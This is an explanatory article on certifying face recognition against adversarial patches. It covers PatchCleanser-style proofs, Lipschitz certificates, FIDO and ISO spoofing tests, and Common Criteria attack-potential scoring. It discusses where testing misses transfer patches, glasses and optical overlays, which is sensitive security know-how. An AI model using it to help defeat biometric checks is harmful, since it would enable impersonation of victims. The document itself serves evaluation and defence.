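The method verified 91% of 100 test pictures of handwritten digits, compared with 70% for the best older method. The pictures were 28 by 28 pixels, and the network had only two hidden layers of 20 units each. The older methods assume changes across the whole picture, which may partly explain their lower scores. On a larger network with ordinary training, two of the older methods verified 84%, compared with 69% for the new one.

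The attacker in this test was also very weak, able to alter only one group of four grey pixels by a change of length up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Repainting four pixels from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, which is 20 times that limit. Nakagawa and colleagues leave high-resolution pictures and modern networks to later research, so the 91% does not yet apply to a face recognition product.

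### From a list of classes to a match

PatchCleanser's proof requires only that $F$ gives one answer for each picture. A comparison with a stored record does that. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of a face, $e_r$ the stored embedding of record $r$, and $\tau$ the threshold. Then

$$F_r(x) = \begin{cases} \text{match} & \text{if } \cos(f(x), e_r) \ge \tau \\ \text{no match} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

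is a classifier with two classes, and the theorem applies to it. The application to verification here, including the example and the rules compared below, is a derivation from the theorem and not a published result.

A rejection is certified against impersonation if the similarity is below $\tau$ in every picture with one or two masks. An acceptance is certified against dodging if the similarity is at least $\tau$ in all of them.

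Consider an invented system with a threshold of 0.40 and three overlapping masks: A over the forehead, B over the eyes and nose, and C over the mouth and chin. Every permitted patch fits completely under at least one of them. A tester measures these similarities on clean photos:

| Masks in place | Stranger compared with the victim's record | Genuine user compared with their own record |
|---|---|---|
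| A | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| B and C | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The stranger's similarity never exceeds 0.21, so the rejection is certified. Suppose the stranger wears a forehead patch that raises the similarity to 0.47 under mask B and 0.52 under mask C. Under mask A it is still 0.10, because A hides the patch. Two of the three answers are "match", and the minority answer is "no match". The second round checks the minority answer and gets similarities of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.13, which all give "no match". The system therefore rejects the stranger, as it would for any other permitted patch.

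The system accepts the genuine user on a clean photo because all three single-mask pictures match. But two of the mask pairs lower the similarity below 0.40, so the acceptance isn't certified and an attack can succeed. If the user wants to avoid recognition and wears a forehead patch that lowers the similarity to 0.20 under mask B and 0.25 under mask C, the majority answer is "no match". The minority answer, "match" under mask A, fails the second round when mask B covers the eyes, so the system returns "no match".

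Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would certify both decisions in this example, but it would also raise the FMR for everybody.

### Rejections are easier to certify than acceptances

Masks remove information, so they tend to lower a genuine user's similarity to their own record. A stranger's similarity is usually low already. Raising the threshold makes it easier to certify rejections and harder to certify acceptances.

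The FMR also gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons would have a certified rejection. Suppose the FMR on masked pictures averages 1 in 10,000 over all 666 combinations. The chance that a random stranger matches in at least one of them is then at most $666 \times 0.0001$, or about 6.7%, so at least 93.3% of such comparisons would have a certified rejection. This estimate assumes a random victim, but an attacker may choose one who looks like them. The FMR could also be much higher on masked pictures than on ordinary ones, particularly if the network was not trained on faces with blocks over them.

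A system that only needs protection against impersonation can use a simpler rule and accept a face only if it matches under each of the 36 single masks. The system then rejects a patched stranger whenever their clean face does not match under the mask that hides the patch. The tester only has to check the 36 single-mask pictures, and with the same average FMR, at most 0.36% of random strangers would lack a certificate. A watchlist can use the opposite rule and report a match if the face matches under any of the single masks. This protects against dodging but may produce up to 36 times as many false matches.

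| Decision rule | Rejection certified if | Acceptance certified if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if every single-mask picture matches | no single-mask picture matches | no general certificate | more rejected genuine users |
| Accept if any single-mask picture matches | no general certificate | every single-mask picture matches | more false matches |
| PatchCleanser's two rounds | no picture with one or two masks matches | every picture with one or two masks matches | fewer certified decisions |

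The stricter acceptance rule resembles Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that raises an alarm when it suspects a patch instead of trying to recover the right answer. Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with the same masks as PatchCleanser, where it certified up to 74.3% of photos against a 2% patch. They object that an attacker can trigger the alarm at will. This would be dangerous in a driverless car, but at a login the attacker gains nothing from being turned away, and a genuine user can fall back on a PIN.

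The number of genuine users who would fail the stricter rule has to be measured. There appears to be no published certified accuracy against patches for face verification, with either this rule or PatchCleanser's. *RADAP* (2023) is designed to protect face recognition against diverse adversarial patches, but it is an empirical defence without a certificate. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses adversarial training, and mentions certified patch defences only as classification methods that reduce clean accuracy. PatchCleanser has since removed most of that loss for ordinary pictures. The loss may be larger for faces, because two strangers differ much less than a dog and a cat.

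### Patch size, and the trouble with glasses

All of these guarantees hold only up to the patch size the defender assumed. With masks 64 pixels wide and a step of 33, a patch 33 pixels wide can sit where no single mask fully covers it. The proof then fails, although an attack may still be difficult. Xiang and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate of patch size. In their tests, overestimating the patch area by a factor of four barely affected clean accuracy but gradually reduced certified accuracy.

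Glasses are a difficult case because they are wide. The printed pair that Pautov and colleagues wore was 16.5 cm across, and a rectangle of the same proportions in a face picture of 112 by 112 pixels might measure 90 by 35. With six masks along each side, every mask would have to be 93 by 47 pixels, which is about 35% of the picture, and two masks can hide 70%. A genuine user would rarely match on what remained, so few acceptances would be certifiable. A rejection might still be certifiable, but the single-mask rule would then require genuine users to match with a third of the picture missing.

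The defender could use masks shaped like glasses frames, or place masks only around the eyes. This would leave more of the face visible, but the certificate would cover only patterns of that shape or in that place, so an attacker could switch to a forehead sticker. To cover both attacks, the defender needs masks for each, plus every combination of the two if the attacker can wear both at once. For $K$ separate patches, the PatchCleanser check needs all combinations of $2K$ masks.

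### Alignment and changes outside the patch

The proof compares two pictures that are identical outside the patch, but in a face recognition system they may differ elsewhere by the time they reach the network. If a patch shifts the face detector's box or a landmark by a few pixels, the software crops and rotates the face differently, and nearly every pixel changes. Masking the aligned face cannot undo this shift. Croft and colleagues observed such shifts in the detector's box under faint noise.

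One solution is to mask the original camera picture and treat everything after that, including detection and alignment, as part of $F$. This works because PatchCleanser makes no assumption about $F$, so the proof also covers patches that shift the detector's box. However, the detector then has to find a face with one or two masks over it. If it finds none, the system can answer "no match", which is harmless for certified rejections but makes acceptances harder to certify. The limit on patch size then applies to the camera picture, where the same sticker covers more pixels the closer the attacker stands.

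Physical objects also change the image outside the area they cover. Thick frames cast shadows on the cheeks, and a bright phone screen may light up the chin or make the camera adjust its exposure for the whole picture. Small changes like these may not affect the decision, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Optical overlays violate the assumption. Ghost Attack reflects another face across the attacker's own, so only a mask over the whole face would remove it, which would leave nothing to recognise. Light patterns projected onto large parts of the face raise the same problem.

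Even when every assumption holds, the certificate covers only the matching decision. A buyer cannot use it to judge whether PAD would recognise the patch or stop somebody who holds up an ordinary photo of the victim.

### A certificate for faint noise on faces

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) published a certificate specifically for face recognition in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, but it limits the total change over all pixels rather than the size of a patch. They describe it as the first certificate for open-set face recognition.

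Their condition is that the network must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embedding can never move further than the picture does:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le \|x - x'\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. If the embedding is far enough from the decision boundary, a small change to the picture cannot move it across. The certified radius is the largest change for which this is guaranteed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that certifying a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant requires only one run of the model, while PatchCleanser requires hundreds.

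Paik and colleagues found that the radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before the system scales it to one. Elementary geometry shows why. If the embedding has length $\ell$ and its angle to the victim's record is $\theta$, while the threshold corresponds to an angle $\theta_\tau$, then it has to move by at least

$$\rho = \ell \, \sin|\theta - \theta_\tau|$$

to cross the boundary, as long as the two angles differ by no more than 90 degrees. For a stranger with a similarity of 0.12 and a threshold of 0.40, the angles are about 83 and 66 degrees, and $\rho$ is about 0.29 times $\ell$. With the usual training for face recognition, Paik and colleagues obtained only very small radii, so they propose a different training method that yields larger ones.

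A patch is far outside this range. In a face picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a patch covering 5% of the area contains about 627 of the 12,544 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker can change about 1,882 values, each by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible L2 change is therefore $\sqrt{1882}$, or about 43.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, which gives a sense of how large certified radii usually are for image classifiers.

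| Change to the picture | L2 size |
|---|---|
| Certified radius in the ImageNet result | 0.14 |
| One pixel repainted from black to white | 1.7 |
| 5% patch that changes every colour value by 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 5% patch with the largest possible change | 43 |

The ImageNet radius does not cover even one fully repainted pixel, and the largest change a patch can make is about 300 times that radius. *LipNeXt* reports further progress with larger 1-Lipschitz networks, but better networks cannot solve this problem, because the radius of 43 needed to cover the largest change would make face recognition useless. If a stranger's photo and the victim's differ by 0.2 per colour value (as a root mean square), their L2 distance is $0.2 \times \sqrt{37632}$, or about 39. A system that guaranteed to reject everything within 43 of the stranger's photo would therefore also have to reject the victim's.

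## FIDO certification: spoofing tests in accredited laboratories

Laboratory tests cover what a mathematical certificate leaves out, including the camera and the spoofing checks. Suppose a vendor wants the FIDO Alliance to certify a face login for phones under version 4.1 of its *Biometrics Requirements*. The Alliance has two programmes for certifying face recognition, one for login devices such as phones and one for services that compare a selfie with the photo in an identity document.

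### Who may run the tests

The vendor needs an independent laboratory with FIDO accreditation. According to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories*, a laboratory must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and show that it can measure recognition errors and test PAD. Accreditation under NVLAP, NIST's programme for testing laboratories, counts as evidence. Testers attend a training course and must pass an exam. The laboratory must renew its accreditation every three years.

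None of these conditions concerns machine learning. A laboratory can also qualify through earlier security evaluations of biometric products, but the evaluations FIDO lists deal with verification in general or with fake fingerprints. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can run a spoofing test properly, but not that its staff could compute an effective transfer attack.

### Fifteen people and 2,100 attacks

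The vendor chooses the similarity threshold, which then stays fixed throughout the tests. The laboratory first measures ordinary errors. A transaction may include several tries and should take no more than 30 seconds. The laboratory counts errors per transaction, and FIDO therefore uses the terms false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) instead of FMR and FNMR, which describe single comparisons.

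For the spoofing test, the laboratory enrols 15 people and selects 14 attack species. Six, such as a printed photo, belong to Level A, which means an amateur could prepare them within a day using ordinary equipment. The other eight belong to Level B and take up to a week, some skill, or material that is harder to get, such as a video of the victim. The laboratory makes one attack object for each person and species, 210 in all, and presents each object ten times, for 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total.

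The result is the IAPAR, the share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts. This rate has to stay within the limit for every species (type of spoof), so a product can't offset a weakness against masks by doing well against photos.

| Certificate | People in the FAR and FRR tests | FAR limit | FRR limit | IAPAR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login device, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per species |
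| Login device, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per species |
| Login device, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species |
| Login device, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per species |
| Selfie and document, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall |
| Selfie and document, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall |

(Elsewhere in the requirements, the FAR limit of 0.01% also applies to BioLevel 2. But 25 people form only 300 pairs, far too few to confirm such a low rate.)

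A limit of 7% allows 10 successful attacks out of 150, and a limit of 15% allows 22. For FAR and FRR, FIDO allows for chance by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit. For IAPAR, it compares the raw rate with the limit. If the 150 transactions were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

The transactions are not independent, because the laboratory presents each object to the same product ten times. If an attack always works against one of the 15 people and never against the other 14, it succeeds exactly 10 times, and the product still passes at the strictest level. Transfer patches could plausibly produce this pattern, because the same method can work for one pair of attacker and victim and fail for another.

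If instead every transaction has a 7% chance of success, repeated tries help the attacker. FIDO's identity document programme allows up to five transactions, so the attacker would get in about 30% of the time ($1-0.93^5 \approx 0.30$).

The laboratory sends its report to the vendor and then to FIDO. The report gives the IAPAR of each species, identifies the most successful one, and describes how the testers made the objects and how experienced they were. The laboratory must not show the report to anyone else, but the vendor may. A login device's certificate states the level and its IAPAR limit, so a buyer has to ask the vendor which attacks the laboratory tried.

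### What APCER, BPCER and IAPAR can register

FIDO bases its spoofing tests on the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). Three of its measures matter most here.

| Measure | What it counts | Part under test |
|---|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | attacks of one species that PAD takes for genuine users | PAD |
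| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | genuine presentations that PAD takes for attacks | PAD |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | impersonation attempts with one species that the system accepts | the whole system |

In the earlier example, PAD accepted 80% of patched attackers as live and the recognition network matched 30% to the victim. If 25% got past both, the APCER is 80% and the IAPAR is 25%. The BPCER doesn't change, because it counts only genuine users.

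Only the IAPAR counts patches that both pass PAD and fool the recognition network. The APCER would still be 80% if the patch had no effect on the network. An APCER near zero for patches would still be reassuring about impersonation, but a high one would not show whether the patches make impersonation possible.

A product can also achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting almost everybody. To expose this, laboratories can report RIAPAR, which the *Attestation Letter* (2025) from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, defines as the sum of IAPAR and FNMR. Idiap recorded 1,200 attack transactions in that test, with 4,583 individual attempts, or almost four per transaction, whereas genuine users needed hardly more than one. A laboratory that counted attempts instead of transactions could therefore report a much lower success rate for the same attacks.

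Some commercial tests cover only PAD. The American laboratory iBeta explains in *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* that it reports APCER and BPCER for these tests and measures matches only when it tests a full system. If a vendor submits only its PAD module, the testers cannot see whether a patch fools the recognition network. iBeta's letters confirm that a test followed the ISO standard, but iBeta notes that this does not certify the product.

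ISO/IEC define separate measures for dodging, such as the share of concealment attempts that end in rejection, but FIDO sets no limits for them. This makes sense for a phone, whose owner usually wants to be recognised, but the operator of a watchlist can't learn anything about dodging from a FIDO certificate.

### Could a laboratory test a patch?

The FIDO Alliance lists ten examples of face attack species: photos from an office printer, photos from a photo laboratory, photos on a screen, videos on a screen, three grades of deepfake, paper masks, masks made of materials such as silicone, and 3D-printed faces. All ten imitate the victim's face, and none is a pattern computed to change a network's output.

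A laboratory could still add one, because the list is only a set of examples. ISO/IEC define a species as a class of attack objects made by the same method but based on different people's features. Patches computed by one method for 15 victims would fit this definition. The standard also gives the example of one type of alteration to several people's fingerprints, so the objects in a species need not be copies of the victim's features. An annex classifies known types of attack, but it is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements, so a laboratory may test attacks that the annex leaves out.

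FIDO's rules leave room for computed patches in two ways, although they do not name such patches or require any laboratory to try one. First, cutting eye holes in a photo or processing the image creates a new species, and the same logic would apply to a photo with a computed pattern. Second, four of the eight Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology. The laboratory selects them and FIDO's biometric secretariat approves them. A patch computed against face recognition networks seems to be a reasonable candidate.

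In practice, a laboratory that wanted to use patches would run into several difficulties. One is the level. An attack belongs to Level C if it needs an expert, more than a week or specially made equipment, and any one of these is enough. The certificate requires no Level C attacks. Developing a new transfer attack probably takes an expert, while running published code may not. FIDO expects the ratings to change as knowledge of an attack spreads, so the same patch could move from Level C to Level B. (The ratings derive from a broader scheme for scoring attack potential, meaning what an attack costs in time, skill and equipment.)

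The quality check is also a problem for patches. Before the test, the laboratory has to confirm that each object is suitable, for example by using it successfully on another biometric system without PAD. This works well for masks, because it saves the laboratory from testing masks that resemble nobody. For a patch, the other system is another surrogate, and success on a surrogate doesn't reliably predict success on the product. The check could therefore discard patches that would have fooled the product.

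The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials well in advance. This does little harm if the recipe is to print a photo, but a recipe for computing patches would let the vendor train on similar patches. Zhang and Sun found the same problem with public test images.

### What zero successes in 100 attacks can show

Some laboratories already test Level C attacks outside FIDO's programmes. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a 2026 test of TrueID, a Verichains product. The laboratory BixeLab ran 100 attack transactions with four Level C species, a design it calls Level 3. The article doesn't report how many attacks succeeded.

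Suppose that none did and that BixeLab used each species 25 times. The earlier calculation for 300 failed attempts works for any number $n$ of independent attacks. The 95% upper bound is the success probability $p$ at which the chance that they all fail is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 100 attacks the bound is about 3%, and with the 25 attacks of a single species it is about 11% (the rule of three gives 12%).

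An attacker can choose the most effective species, so the 11% figure matters more than the 3%. ISO/IEC give an example with two systems and ten species. One system detects 90% of all attacks but misses every attack of the tenth species, while the other detects 85% of the attacks of each species. An attacker who learns of the first system's weakness can get past it every time, despite its higher average.

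Even the 11% bound depends on the 25 attacks being independent, and they may not be if several imitate the same person. According to Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*, another BixeLab test, of software from Oz Forensics, also used 100 attacks and four species, and the software made no errors. The attacks imitated only five people, so with an even split, each combination of person and species came up five times. If repeated attempts with the same combination always have the same outcome, the test contains only five independent results per species. The table shows how much this could change the bound, with FIDO's larger design for comparison.

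| Test with no successful attacks | Independent results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| BixeLab, all four species | 100 | 3% |
| BixeLab, one species | 25 | 11% |
| BixeLab, one species, one result per person | 5 | 45% |
| FIDO, one species | 150 | 2% |
| FIDO, one species, one result per person | 15 | 18% |

The true bounds probably lie somewhere between the two extremes for each laboratory. More people would help more than more repetitions.

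All of these bounds apply only to the species tested. ISO/IEC warn that error rates for one set of attack objects may not hold for another, and that a tester with different skills may get a higher or lower rate for the same species. According to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, BixeLab considers its own test results meaningful only in relation to the specific attacks, test method and product version. The Oz test also measured APCER and BPCER, so it would not have shown whether an attack fooled a recognition network.

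In Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*, BixeLab's general manager, Somya Singh, explains that attack levels reflect factors such as the attacker's time and expertise, and that a higher level does not mean a more dangerous attack. A patch that anybody can download and print might be rated at a low level and still work against a product that withstands silicone masks.

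Laboratories also set different limits on how many attacks may succeed. iBeta accepts none at its Level 1, up to 1% at Level 2 and up to 5% at Level 3, the hardest test. Of the 31 letters on its list from January to mid-July 2026, only three were for Level 3.

### The same detectors in poor light

A laboratory result may not hold in other conditions, even if the attacks stay the same. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, examined nine commercial PAD systems. The researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone. In two conditions, one in office light and the other in near-darkness, staff guided the volunteers. In the third, an app took the picture automatically in a well-lit room, as it would when somebody opens a bank account from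 home.

The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues checked whether the BPCER stayed below 3% on all three phones, and used a statistical model to estimate the rate for a typical system.

| Condition | Systems below 3% on every phone | Estimated BPCER of a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
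| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The phone also made a large difference. One system rejected almost no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A test with only the Samsung would have missed most of the problem. Automatic capture was tested in warmer light than the staffed tests used, so the app may not be the only cause of the extra errors.

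The study included no attacks, so it does not show directly whether PAD misses more of them in poor light. A system that flags more presentations as attacks in the dark might even catch more real ones. But Howard and colleagues point out that an operator with many angry customers may loosen the settings, which would weaken attack detection in good light too. The laboratory's APCER or IAPAR would then describe a configuration that the operator no longer uses.

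FIDO's tests might not reveal this problem. The laboratory has to vary factors such as light, pose and expression when it measures the FRR, but the FIDO Alliance doesn't always require tests in environments that only inconvenience users.

### What patch tests would add

FIDO's accredited laboratories already do much of what the research on patches does not. They are independent of the vendor and test complete products on fifteen people of different ages and both sexes. That is a small group, but larger than those in the tests of DiPA and GaP. The laboratories also log every interaction with the product and keep the threshold fixed.

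ISO and IEC caution that different laboratories may not be able to reproduce each other's PAD error rates. FIDO's secretariat tries to limit the differences by checking that the species of attack instrument used by each laboratory are roughly equivalent. Patches might be easier to standardise than handmade masks because two laboratories can print the same file, although their printers would still differ.

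The laboratories would most need expertise in choosing surrogate models and computing attacks, because a low IAPAR might otherwise reflect only a weak method. They would also need more wearers, because a patch has to make the system mistake one particular attacker for one particular victim, whereas a mask of the victim looks much the same on anyone. FIDO's one object per enrolled person would cover only 15 pairs of attacker and victim.

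FIDO's procedure for measuring the FAR could make effective patches much easier to find. The vendor supplies software that compares stored recordings with enrolled faces and returns "accept" or "reject". If the laboratory could edit those recordings, it could try thousands of patterns before printing any, including through query-based attacks on the product itself. It could then estimate the worst case better than with patches made using a few surrogate models. FIDO's rules don't provide for this use, and the laboratory would still need to confirm the results in front of the camera.

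The attacks would also need to be updated regularly. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos, another kind of computed attack, to Levels A and B in August 2023. Adding patches in the same way would at least set a minimum standard, but a fixed recipe would soon become outdated. If laboratories are to keep changing their surrogate models and methods without telling vendors the details, FIDO will have to relax its rule that vendors receive the recipes in advance.

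## Common Criteria evaluation: rating an attack by what it costs

Laboratories that test products for FIDO choose their attacks before the test begins. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, also requires the evaluator to look for new attacks and to estimate what an attacker would need to carry out each one that succeeds. This approach suits adversarial patches better than a fixed list of attacks does, because researchers keep finding new ways to compute patches.

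Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a security target, a document stating which threats the product withstands and how closely the evaluator should examine it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against it. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which about 30 countries recognise, within limits, under an agreement.

ISO/IEC 19989 adapts the scheme to biometrics in three parts. Part 1, *Information security* (2020), adds security requirements for biometric products and extra tasks for evaluators. Part 2 covers recognition errors, and Part 3 covers PAD.

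Agreement on how to evaluate presentation attack detection (PAD) came slowly. CEN's *European requirements for biometric products Part 5 WD* (2024), a working draft from the European standards body, includes a comment from BIO-iTC, a group that writes Common Criteria requirements for biometrics. BIO-iTC reported that laboratories had evaluated or were evaluating six mobile devices against its requirements, all without PAD tests, because the countries in the Common Criteria agreement had no shared method for assessing weaknesses in PAD. The group planned to make PAD testing mandatory soon.

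### Known attacks and the search for new ones

Common Criteria divides the evaluator's work into classes, two of which matter for patches. ATE covers functional tests, and AVA covers vulnerability analysis.

In the testing part of the evaluation (ATE), the evaluator uses known kinds of attack object to check that presentation attack detection (PAD) works as the vendor claims. ISO/IEC set minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, so a product can pass even if a few attacks succeed.

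In AVA, the evaluator acts as an attacker, looks for possible weaknesses and varies the attack objects to exploit them. A single attack fails the product if the evaluator can make it work and it is within the means of the attackers named in the security target. If the attack is beyond those attackers' means, the product can pass even though the evaluator knows how to defeat it.

Suppose a laboratory presents patterned glasses 150 times and gets in 5 times, a rate of 3.3%. The product would pass an ATE test with a limit of 7%. An AVA evaluator would examine the five successes. If they all happened when the wearer looked slightly down, and the glasses nearly always work in that position, the product fails unless the attack requires too many resources.

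CEN's draft combines the two approaches. It prescribes the attack objects and the number of trials, but after a failed trial the attacker analyses what went wrong and may change the method. In the draft's profile for remote identity checks, a product fails after a single match, whereas FIDO's strictest limit allows 10 successes out of 150.

The draft's rule is less strict than it looks because some of its samples are small. The same profile requires 60 trials with videos and 80 with cheap masks, but only 20 with advanced masks. If trials are independent, a product that accepts an advanced mask 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of rejecting it in all 20 ($0.95^{20}$).

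### Seven factors and their scores

Attack potential is the effort an attack requires. The draft contains a full scoring table with seven factors, and the evaluator scores each factor twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification is the work of developing the attack and showing for the first time that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it once the method is known.

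| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under 3 days 2/4; under 7 days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; longer 10/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; skilled 2/2; expert 5/4; several experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; several bespoke items 6/10 |
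| Access to the product | easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | easy or not needed 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
| Scrutiny | none 0/0; overseen 2/3 |

The evaluator adds up all the points. A total of 10 or less gets no rating, 11 to 20 is basic, 21 to 30 is enhanced basic, 31 to 40 is moderate, and above 40 is high. The draft links these bands to AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria scale for vulnerability analysis, with basic at level 1 and high at level 4 or 5. In Common Criteria, the lowest-scoring attack that works determines the product's rating, so higher totals are better for the vendor.

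The total depends on both the object and where the attacker uses it. CEN first scores each attack as if there were no special obstacles, then adds points for the conditions where it is used. An automated border gate adds points, for example, because staff watch the travellers, the reference photo is in a passport chip, and an attacker can't easily practise.

| Attack | Base total | At a border gate |
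|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 0 | 17 |
| Ordinary video on a portable screen | 1 | 18 |
| Cheap mask | 5 | 22 |
| Advanced mask, such as silicone | 21 | 37 |

One point can change the band. The draft gives professional make-up a total of 20 and labels it enhanced basic, although its table puts 20 in the basic band.

ISO/IEC 19989-3 has five worked examples of its own, including a 3D face system with PAD and a limit on the number of tries. Another is the wolf attack, in which the attacker uses an input that falsely matches unusually many enrolled people. This is the closest of the five to an adversarial patch, although a wolf does not have to be computed or to target a particular victim.

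### A score for a transfer patch

The following scores are illustrative, not a published rating, and assume a printed patch that lets an attacker impersonate a chosen victim in a remote identity check. For this use, the draft sets access to the product, access to the victim's face and scrutiny to zero, because people use their own phones at home and photos of faces are easy to find. A transfer attack also needs no inside knowledge of the product.

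If nobody has published a method that transfers well, an expert needs more than 25 days to develop one and specialised computers to train surrogate models. If the code and suitable surrogates are free to download, a skilled user can get a patch working within three days on an ordinary computer. In both cases, a skilled user can repeat the attack on another victim in less than a day.

| Factor | No public method: identification | No public method: exploitation | Public code: identification | Public code: exploitation |
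|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other four factors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 17 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The total is 22 without public code and 9 with it. If no other working attack has a lower total, publishing the code lowers the product's rating from enhanced basic to no rating, even though the product and the patch's success rate have not changed. A certificate issued before publication would still show the old rating until somebody repeated the analysis. According to Biometric Update's *BioID biometric liveness detection 99.7% successful in certification refresh*, accredited laboratories interviewed for a 2025 buyer's guide stressed re-testing for a similar reason, because spoofing methods keep changing.

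The total also depends on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who classes a powerful graphics card as specialised equipment would add two points for identification and four for exploitation. With public code, the total would then rise from 9 to 15, and the product would keep a basic rating.

The score also doesn't directly measure how often an attack works. A patch that fools the product for one victim in fifty may take as much effort to make as one that works for every victim. The evaluator can allow for this by adding time for failed attempts, but needs to know the success rate to do so.

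### What secrecy is worth

Vendors benefit from keeping their products closed under the factors for knowledge and access. The draft adds 17 points to the total for an attack at a border gate. Of these, 8 are for identification, because the attacker needs restricted information, has difficulty getting access to a gate for practice, and works under observation.

An attacker can avoid all three obstacles by preparing a transfer patch at home with surrogate models. An evaluator could therefore leave out the 8 points and give the patch with public code a total of 18, which is basic. Another evaluator might object that identification includes showing that the attack works on the real product, which requires a gate, and arrive at 26, which is enhanced basic.

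The lower total seems more realistic for an attacker willing to walk up to a gate with an untested patch. But such an attacker risks arrest if the patch fails, and the draft accounts for that risk only through the three points for being overseen during exploitation.

Keeping the network's parameters secret also adds fewer points to the attack's rating than one might expect. If a patch worked only when computed on the product's own network, and the evaluator rated the parameters as critical information, the total would rise by 11 points. In the remote case with public code, the total would then be 20, which is still rated basic.

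### The CLR Labs evaluation of Innovatrics

An evaluation from 2026 shows how little of this analysis may reach the public. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that the French laboratory CLR Labs renewed the Level 2 certification of Face Liveness, a PAD product from Innovatrics. CLR Labs tested it under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and ISO/IEC 19989-3 with physical attacks such as printed photos, screen replays and masks. Level 2 corresponds to "substantial" assurance in European rules, and Innovatrics is now working towards Level 3, or "high".

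Innovatrics describes the result as continued conformity with both standards. The article doesn't mention patches, or report how many attacks CLR Labs made, how many succeeded, which version of the product it tested, or which AVA_VAN level it applied. A buyer therefore can't tell how much the evaluators searched for new attacks rather than working through known ones. Like other tests of PAD alone, the evaluation doesn't cover the recognition network.

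Other public records contain more detail. Biometric Update's *Unissey, ME Group face biometrics each pass liveness compliance testing* describes an earlier Level 2 test in which CLR Labs spent two months making more than 2,000 attacks, some using silicone or latex masks, on phones and desktop computers. Idiap's *Attestation Letters* lists the date of each letter and the exact client and server versions of the Mobai face app that the institute tested.

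The test method is not public either. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, lists face PAD tests under both standards as an internal method, which appears to belong to CLR Labs, judging by its number. The laboratory also has its own certification department, CLR Cert, which issued the certificates described in Biometric Update's *InfoCert liveness passes CLR Cert tests for PAD, injection attack detection*. In a national Common Criteria scheme, a separate authority would review the laboratory's work. The Innovatrics certificate therefore appears to draw on Common Criteria methods without being a Common Criteria certificate.

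### Patches in the European face requirements

CEN's draft from March 2024 mentions neither adversarial examples nor patches. It includes glasses only as something genuine users may wear. Its attack tests concentrate on impersonation, with a note that the committee may extend them, so dodging has no test of its own yet. But the draft says nobody can specify the attack tests completely, because attack methods change. This would give a laboratory some grounds for trying a patch.

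The make-up test comes closest. A make-up artist with more than five years' experience, who may also use prostheses, tries to make the attacker look like the victim. The attack counts only if the attacker's similarity to the victim reaches a threshold in a reference program built from public software. For patches, this requirement would have the same weakness as FIDO's quality check, because laboratories would discard any patch that didn't transfer to the reference program.

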